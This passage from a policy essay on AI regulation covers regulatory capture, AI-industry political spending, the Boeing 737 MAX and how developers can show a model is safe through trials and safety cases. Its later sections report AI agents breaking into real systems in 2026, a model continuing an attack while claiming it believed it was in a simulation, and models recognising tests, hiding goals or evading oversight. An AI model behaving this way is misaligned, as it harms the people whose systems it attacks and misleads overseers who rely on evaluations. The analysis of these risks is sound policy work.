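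Companies also hold much of the information that officials need. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have an advantage. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can produce more of them.

Company funding can distort research without changing any researcher's mind. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can supply, and companies can choose to support those who already agree with them. If researchers are evenly split over a proposed rule and a company funds only its opponents, officials will hear more from the opponents.

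Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts with them. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. Some expected more moves once rules existed, because companies that had to follow the rules would value the people who had written them.

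Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, and most thought that American AI policy had not been captured. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that legal barriers made little difference when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample is small, and the counts reflect how many experts thought of each channel of influence, not how much it changes policy. Only four experts considered donations important, and they were speaking before AI companies and investors began giving on today's scale.

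Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms of capture and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or to get around existing law. They want the public to treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how common it is. Their list is also very broad. It includes copyright violations, though a company can violate copyright without capturing the officials who enforce it.

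### Evidence in public comments

Before issuing a rule, a US agency generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. According to one theory of capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical material at this stage. If so, companies' comments should contain more technical material than other people's.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing mass mailings, very short comments and some others. They checked a language model's accuracy on comments they had labelled by hand, then used it to extract the sources that each comment cited.

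Businesses cited sources less often than any other type of organisation did. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which typically represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

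Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture regulators through comments alone, and that businesses which call for evidence-based policy supply rather little evidence. But their sample of businesses includes any company that commented on AI, so the results may not describe frontier developers. A developer can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may find that more persuasive than a list of articles. Comments are public, so a company would probably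 save its most sensitive arguments for a private meeting. Earlier research on other industries, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

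The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

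This split shows that the industry is not united in wanting weak rules. By June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in New York City, where one candidate was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation.

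Both networks then largely avoided close races. When Sledge analysed federal records in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest sum for such a race was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

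The networks' overall win rates look better but mean little. Shortly after the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry produces such figures by giving small amounts to candidates who would win anyway. The industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

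In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The results support him on competitive elections, at least while the industry is unpopular, but they are weaker evidence against capture. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may decide not to write a similar law, and no election result will show that. Donations to candidates in safe seats may buy access later. Voters are also unlikely to notice an agency's choice of testing methods, even if they notice datacentres and attack advertisements.

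Two rival networks may restrain each other, but both depend on donors with a stake in frontier AI, so neither is likely to campaign for a ban on building it.

### Whether safety warnings are a bid for protection

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen applied an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to AI regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and free software.

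Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race, and would make the rest of the industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the same strategy in general terms. A large company asks the government to turn its existing practices into law, which costs the company little and forces competitors to catch up.

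OpenAI's record doesn't fit Andreessen's charge well. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, as Stigler would predict. But TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act. In 2024, the company opposed California's SB 1047, as did Google and Meta. In May 2025, Altman told senators that a requirement for government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company seeking protection from newcomers should have wanted licences more as its lead became more valuable, but OpenAI's support for them fell.

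Anthropic's record is closer to what Karpf describes. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported the three state laws, which mostly require things it was already doing. But its June framework includes a power to block models, which goes well beyond existing practice.

The thresholds are strong evidence against the claim that these laws protect large companies from small ones. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. If every developer had to pay, the law would be a serious barrier to entry. The thresholds in the state laws and in Anthropic's June framework spare start-ups most of that cost. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would still pay 1%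 of its revenue, so the rules may slightly favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones.

Limits on pace could affect competition more, though whom they help depends on their design. Under the conditional pause that Amodei proposes, the leader has to stop first, while its rivals can continue until they catch up. A leader that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to request this. The charge of self-interest fits export controls on chips much better, because they hold back Chinese developers, some of which release capable models for free that compete with Anthropic's. Amodei defends the controls on grounds of national security, and they could both serve that purpose and protect Anthropic from competition.

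Sceptics of AI regulation disagree about whether the companies would capture their regulator. Dickinson expects laws written for a new technology to entrench the largest companies. But the evidence so far favours Ball, who says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades and have preferred to exploit existing rules.

A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its proposal is good. Bootleggers gained from the Sunday ban whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm. In the race described earlier, a penalty that binds both developers benefits them and everyone else. Andreessen has interests of his own, since his firm invests in AI companies that regulation might restrict.

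### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation, Amodei's preferred model for AI, has also had a well-documented failure of oversight. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 such employees.

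Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without training their pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training was needed. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

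Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know this. The software also relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading made it push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, there could be up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

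In 2020, after an investigation, the House Transportation Committee called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

This was weak capture, and it didn't require bribes. The FAA relied for information on people whose careers depended on Boeing. An AI agency would start in a worse position, without the FAA's decades of experience and well-tested methods. The independent evaluators in Anthropic's June framework would improve on Boeing's arrangement, though the developer would still hire them, at least at first.

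The MAX is also a case people remember because it went wrong. Under the same system of delegation, no major US airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. The state could also respond to the failure in ways that an auditor under a voluntary scheme could not. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Congress gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

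### Capture without a government

The risk of capture counts against binding law only if the alternatives are less vulnerable to it, and private oversight has a poor record. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the business to a competitor, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Ball's private certifiers and the auditors promised in the White House accord would also depend for income on the companies they assess.

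A captured government can do damage that a captured auditor can't, by abolishing other safeguards. Suppose the companies' own caution prevents 40 of every 100 dangerous releases, and state laws and lawsuits prevent 12 of the remaining 60. If a captured government abolished those laws and blocked those lawsuits, 12 more dangerous releases would go ahead.

| Arrangement | Dangerous releases prevented, out of 100 |
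|---|---|
| No federal agency | 52 |
| Captured federal agency, state laws and lawsuits kept | About 57 |
| Captured federal agency, state laws and lawsuits overridden | 46 |
| Independent federal agency, state laws and lawsuits overridden | 70 |

The captured agency here stops only a tenth of the dangerous releases that would otherwise go ahead, while the independent one stops half. The captured agency is still better than none if it adds to the other safeguards, but worse than none if it replaces them. Someone who fears capture therefore has good reason to oppose a federal law that overrides state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants, but less reason to oppose one that leaves them in place.

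### Making capture harder

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the standard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the state's regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

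The experiment supports Anthropic's suggestion that agencies assign evaluators to developers at random. Developers could still fund the evaluations through a compulsory levy, as long as they couldn't choose who received the money. The method may work less well for AI, because evaluators can reasonably disagree about what a model's test results mean, whereas a second team can check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so there would also be few to choose from at random.

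An agency needs its own experts to notice when an evaluator or a developer is wrong. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in both government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from industry. Pay is the main obstacle. If an engineer could earn $400,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency would cost that engineer $400,000. Without higher salaries, a ban meant to prevent divided loyalties might leave the agency with nobody to hire. Expertise also won't always lead to stricter rules. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study thought that technical advisers made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme rules.

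Open records make influence easier to detect. Tran and colleagues could study comments because the law requires most agencies to publish them, and researchers could count the European Commission's meetings because officials had registered them. An AI agency could publish records of its meetings with companies and explain in writing whenever its managers overruled its technical staff. Such disclosures might have alerted Congress before the MAX crashes. Some details of dangerous models would have to stay secret, so the agency would need an inspector or a court to check that it wasn't using secrecy to hide favours.

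Several evaluators are safer than one only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading data from the developer, all three may miss it close to 30% of the time. European aviation regulators, for example, relied heavily on the FAA's judgement when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, so their approval added little protection. After the second crash, China and Europe decided for themselves and grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

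## Whether anyone can show that a model is safe

Two crashes convinced regulators that the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous, but before letting it fly again they also needed evidence that Boeing had fixed it. The FAA knew which software was at fault. With an AI model, even an honest, expert evaluator who is independent of the developer may not know what fault to look for or whether the model would show it in a test.

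The demand that developers prove a model safe before they go ahead is easy to confuse with the demand that tests for danger also be able to produce evidence that a model isn't dangerous. Someone can insist on the second and still think that the government, not the developer, should bear the burden of proof.

### Tests that can come out either way

In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest, so that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". He described model cards, the reports developers publish about new models, as an attempt to do this. Frazier recommends that legislators show the same humility.

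Test results can end a pause only if the tests are two-sided, meaning they can show that a model is safe as well as that it is dangerous. Suppose a government halts a training run and orders tests whose only possible results are "dangerous" and "not yet known". Either result extends the pause, which then lasts until officials lose patience or a new government abolishes it. A licensing agency that relied on such tests would never have a reason to grant a licence.

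The better a safety test is at detecting danger, the more a clean result should reassure people. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test never flags a safe model. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a clean result should cut their estimate to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, the estimate should fall to about 8%. If no model could fail the test, the estimate should stay at 10%.

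The same worry lies behind Barnett and colleagues' complaint that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The complaint is partly unfair, because if a model can detect that it is being tested, passing is weak evidence of safety, while failing is still informative. But people who take that view need to say what better evidence would look like. MIRI's researchers would consider lifting their ban one day, and somebody would have to judge when to lift it.

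### Drugs, reactors and the burden of proof

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the developer can proceed if the government has to prove the model unsafe, but must wait if the developer has to prove it safe. Anthropic's June framework mostly leaves the burden of proof with officials, while Amodei's November principle on capability levels shifts it to developers.

Wasil and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers should bear the burden of proof for all high-risk AI. Regulators would list the main dangers and set a maximum acceptable risk for each, and developers would have to show that their work stayed below every limit. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The examples give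 no time period, which a real rule would need, since a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 270 per year.

A developer could offer evidence about how its model behaves, what happens inside the model and how the model was trained. Wasil and colleagues would also examine the developer, including its protection of model weights, its safety culture and its emergency plans.

Drug makers already work under a rule like this. In 1937, an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing whether it was safe, and more than 100 people died. Since 1938, manufacturers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 also that it works. A drug can count as safe without being harmless. For example, the FDA approves chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse.

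Nuclear regulators use numerical safety standards. In the United States, a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

Critics answer that drugs and reactors are exceptions. For most of history, inventors sold what they liked and governments stepped in after the harm became visible, as with asbestos, DDT and leaded petrol. That is broadly true, but asbestos and lead harmed many people while governments waited. A reasonable compromise is to divide the burden of proof. People who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe would first have to give good reasons for thinking so. Each developer would then have to show that its own model won't cause one, since the developer built the model and holds most of the data.

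### Whether a duty to prove safety is a ban

Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that literally required proof would stop all frontier development. A regulator that didn't want this might accept as proof something that would do little to prevent a catastrophe. It could ask for thousands of pages of documents, which only the largest companies could afford to produce, or for proof of something narrow, such as that the model never uses a racial slur.

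One reply is that the law should require evidence instead of proof. American law requires drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, not proof that it will never kill anyone. Wasil and colleagues also ask developers to show that a risk is low, not zero. But requiring evidence instead of proof matters less than where the law sets the limit on risk. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the best available methods can only show that a risk is below 1 in 100, every developer fails and the rule still amounts to a ban.

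Another reply is that a ban would then be the right result. Yudkowsky would say that if nobody can show that a system able to kill everyone is safe, nobody should build it, and the rule has worked. This is persuasive for superintelligence, but less so for a model slightly more capable than last year's, because nobody can prove last year's model safe either, and people use it every day. So the standard should depend on how much harm the model could do if it went wrong.

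Some researchers hope to build AI systems whose design mathematically guarantees certain limits on their behaviour. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments might one day require such designs for the most capable systems. In 2024 they found few formal safety guarantees for frontier models. A guarantee also needs an exact statement of what it rules out, and "never helps anyone to build a weapon" is very hard to express mathematically.

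### What a clean record can show

A single failure, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, can prove that the model is dangerous, but a run of passed tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

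| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that. Drug regulators face the same problem, because the last stage of testing before approval often involves no more than about 3,000 patients and can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000. So they keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

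Trials alone are an impractical way to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. At a million uses a day, showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 110 trillion trials without a catastrophe, or 300,000 years of use. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They would need 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage to confirm their limit by observation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and several have melted down.

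Nuclear engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply in a reactor fails, and then work out how often a chain of failures would damage the core. They can do this because they know how the parts fit together. Nobody yet understands the hundreds of billions of numbers in an AI model well enough to make a similar calculation. Wasil and colleagues count this lack of understanding as a source of risk in its own right.

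Even the 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model behaves badly only in a situation that arises once in ten million uses, such as a real chance to copy itself to an outside server. A sample of 3,000 ordinary uses would almost certainly miss it. Evaluators can do better by creating the situation deliberately, but only if they think of it. They also tend to write many versions of the same scenario. If 3,000 trials are slight variations on 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they count as only about 30 trials, and the limit rises to 1 in 10.

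The evidence is weaker still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises all of them, running more won't help. Amodei warns that a problem could arise in training and stay hidden during testing, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances.

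A model's statements about its own situation don't settle whether it is safe. During one of the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make this evidence more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

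Evaluators also have to choose what to count. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It had overlooked another set of tests, which contained a fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The rate is one break-in per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the last. The second rate is much lower mainly because few of those transcripts showed signs of internet access.

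Showing that a model is safe also depends on someone noticing its failures. The fourth break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz points out that the company started looking only after the events at OpenAI, and he doubts its assurance that it would notice serious misbehavior by its models.

### How a safety case works

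Trials alone can't establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely, so developers have to combine them with other evidence. One way to do this is to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems now write them too.

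A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a model poses a very low risk of catastrophe when its developer uses it with certain safeguards. The author divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and the author states the assumptions behind it. Many authors draw the argument as a diagram so that reviewers can see which claims depend on which. The author has to revise the case when the system or its use changes.

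The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it isn't capable of doing the harm in question. If a model can't plan an attack, it doesn't matter much whether it would try to. Once it can, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop it, and both are harder to show.

Anthropic published something close to a full safety case in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published a fuller report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR reviewed it.

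### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

The February report describes eight ways in which a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. It could deliberately do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code or corrupt the data used to train later models. It could copy itself out of the company, or run inside it without permission. It could sabotage research at another AI developer, or distort decisions in a major government.

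Anthropic argued that each of these contributed little risk, and supported this with four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged both the reasoning behind each claim and the claim itself:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues | Mostly agreed |
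| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agreed |

The second claim gives little reassurance without the third, because an assessment that finds nothing means little if the model could have fooled it. In the earlier example, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models cut the estimated danger from 10% to about 2%. If there is an even chance that a dangerous model could fool the test, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and the estimate falls only to about 6%.

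METR doubted the third claim partly because there were signs that the model could recognise tests. The evaluators also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so they suspected there was more. And they thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from the previous model for that model's good behaviour to be strong evidence.

METR also complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would indicate dangerous goals. It wanted more predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, because tests could prove them wrong. Without such statements in advance, it is hard to know which results would have changed Anthropic's mind, and this bears directly on Amodei's demand for two-sided evidence.

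METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible reasoning for a reviewer, but an agency deciding whether to allow the release couldn't use it, because the public wouldn't have used the model yet.

The same thing happened with a separate risk, that Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, the lowest available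 answer was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and months of public use, and considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

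These reviews are a good sign for the method, because outsiders found real weaknesses in the argument and published them. They also show that the method is still far from something a regulator could use to license models. METR checked whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, which is easier than establishing the conclusion from scratch, and Anthropic could veto publication of the research review.

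### What changed during 2026

A safety case is more credible if bad news can change its conclusions, and Anthropic's risk ratings rose as its models improved. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's break-ins.

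The case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is far more elaborate than the one from February. It separates known from unknown misbehaviour, and widespread problems from ones that appear only in certain circumstances. Its most important claim is that the models probably have no strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks it is probably true for now, but much of the support comes from tests that a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise.

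Anthropic names this as one of four limitations. The others are that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly in larger models, that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour might appear only in hard-to-find circumstances.

Mowshowitz's most serious objection is to the list of eight dangers, which Anthropic kept from its earlier report. Ruling out eight dangers rules out catastrophe only if the list is complete. He argues that the problems at OpenAI were mostly incidental harm by agents pursuing their tasks, including accidental damage to the training process, while Anthropic's list concentrates on intentional sabotage. Every safety case depends on a complete list of dangers, in nuclear power as well as AI, but nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents to learn from.

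Giving evaluators more access helps only partly. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. METR saw much more for its later assessment of AI-led research, but found that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

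Measuring a model's abilities used to be the easier part of showing that it is safe, but it is becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the title of an update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. When a model passes every test of an ability, the tests no longer show its limits, so they can't support the argument that it isn't capable of harm. Developers can also monitor models in use, but nobody can yet rely on monitoring to catch every dangerous action.

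Research on looking inside models has progressed. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no results from it that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. By February 2026, Anthropic was using it as one part of its assessment of Opus 4.6. In 2026, a developer could credibly argue that a particular model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because the model wasn't capable of it, but this argument becomes harder to make with each new model.

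### What would end a pause

A government can end a pause on a fixed date, but development then resumes whether or not anyone has learned anything. It can leave the decision to officials, whom companies will lobby. Or it can set conditions in advance, which requires tests that can provide evidence of safety.

Passing the test that triggered a pause shouldn't be enough to end it. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring during a test, and the government stops further training. The developer could adjust the model to pass that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Better conditions would require the developer to explain the failure, correct its cause and show that the model passes tests the developer hasn't seen. Independent evaluators would write those tests, and the government would say beforehand how many failures it would tolerate.

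Evaluators also need to know how good their tests are. To find out, Wasil and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers train some models to be deceptive and others to be honest, so that both kinds give the same answers. The researchers then ask the developer to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. There might be 100 models, and the developer isn't told how many are deceptive.

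The 3/n rule now helps the developer. If 60 of the models are deceptive and the method finds all of them, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 20 models of that kind. A clean result on a new model would then cut an estimated 10% chance of deception to about 0.6% or less, assuming the method raises no false alarms. The weakness is that deliberately trained deception may look different from deception that develops by accident. In August, Anthropic drew on its experience with deliberately adversarial training to conclude only that hidden and widespread misbehaviour was "somewhat unlikely".

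Whoever sets the conditions must also stick to them. Anthropic's August report changed the wording of two of its danger thresholds. Mowshowitz expects that any leading company whose model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that rules should sometimes become more lenient, but wants much stronger justification for loosening them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. A statute could prevent companies from changing their thresholds, but it would also make a badly designed test harder to replace, which was Amodei's objection to writing rules early.

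If nobody can meet the conditions for years, the length of a pause depends on who bears the burden of proof. With today's tests, a pause that lapses unless officials show a continuing danger will probably end too early, while one that continues until developers show safety may last a very long time. A government could combine the two approaches, for example by keeping the ban on larger models while letting developers and outside researchers study existing ones, so that someone might eventually meet the conditions.

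### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can wrongly block a safe model or wrongly allow a dangerous one. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H).

Suppose that a delay would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and that a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage. The regulator should then block the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. This threshold rises to about 9% if the damage would be only $100 billion, and falls far below 1% if the harm would be human extinction. METR's phrase "very low but not negligible" could describe a risk above or below these thresholds, so a regulator would need evaluators to give numbers, even rough ones.

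Delaying or refusing approval can forfeit real benefits, and officials may give that loss too little weight. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the public knows whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify. Critics said the FDA was too slow when it authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine nine days after Britain. Others said it was too lax in 2021, when it approved an Alzheimer's drug that its own advisers had rejected. An AI regulator would also face pressure both to approve faster and to be stricter. Aviation regulators rarely face both, because few passengers complain that safety standards are too high.

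Blocking a model can also increase danger. Companies could lose a tool that helps them find and repair flaws in software, and customers may move to a less careful developer unless the rule covers all equally capable models.

A government can correct the mistake of blocking a safe model more easily than the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. It can allow a blocked model later, so the loss comes mostly from the delay. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers, though this doesn't undo the harm already done. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. The evidence of safety should therefore be stronger before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

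A regulator can also allow a model to be released in stages, as the FDA does when it lets companies test a drug on a few people before testing it on thousands. If a developer offers a model to 1% of its users and they use it 10,000 times a day, a month without a serious failure provides 300,000 clean trials. This would give regulators some of the evidence from real use that METR relied on, while exposing fewer people. Staged release works for failures that are fairly common and limited in scale. It offers little protection against a model that can do irreversible damage the first time it fails. The earliest stage is also always use inside the company, before customers have seen the model.

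## Whether governments can act in time and across borders

A regulator can stage the release of models only if a legislature has given it the power to hold them back. No US federal statute gives a regulator that power over AI. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties tried to pass rules for frontier developers, but every attempt failed before the November elections.

### Five attempts in the Senate

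Conditions for political action looked unusually good. AI agents had broken into real systems over the summer, and in early September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about their own products. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then backed a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, quotes Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, as saying that no industry had ever asked him for regulation.

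| Proposal | What it would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Developers must design models to prevent catastrophes; government may block unsafe ones; state AI laws overridden | No agreement before the election |
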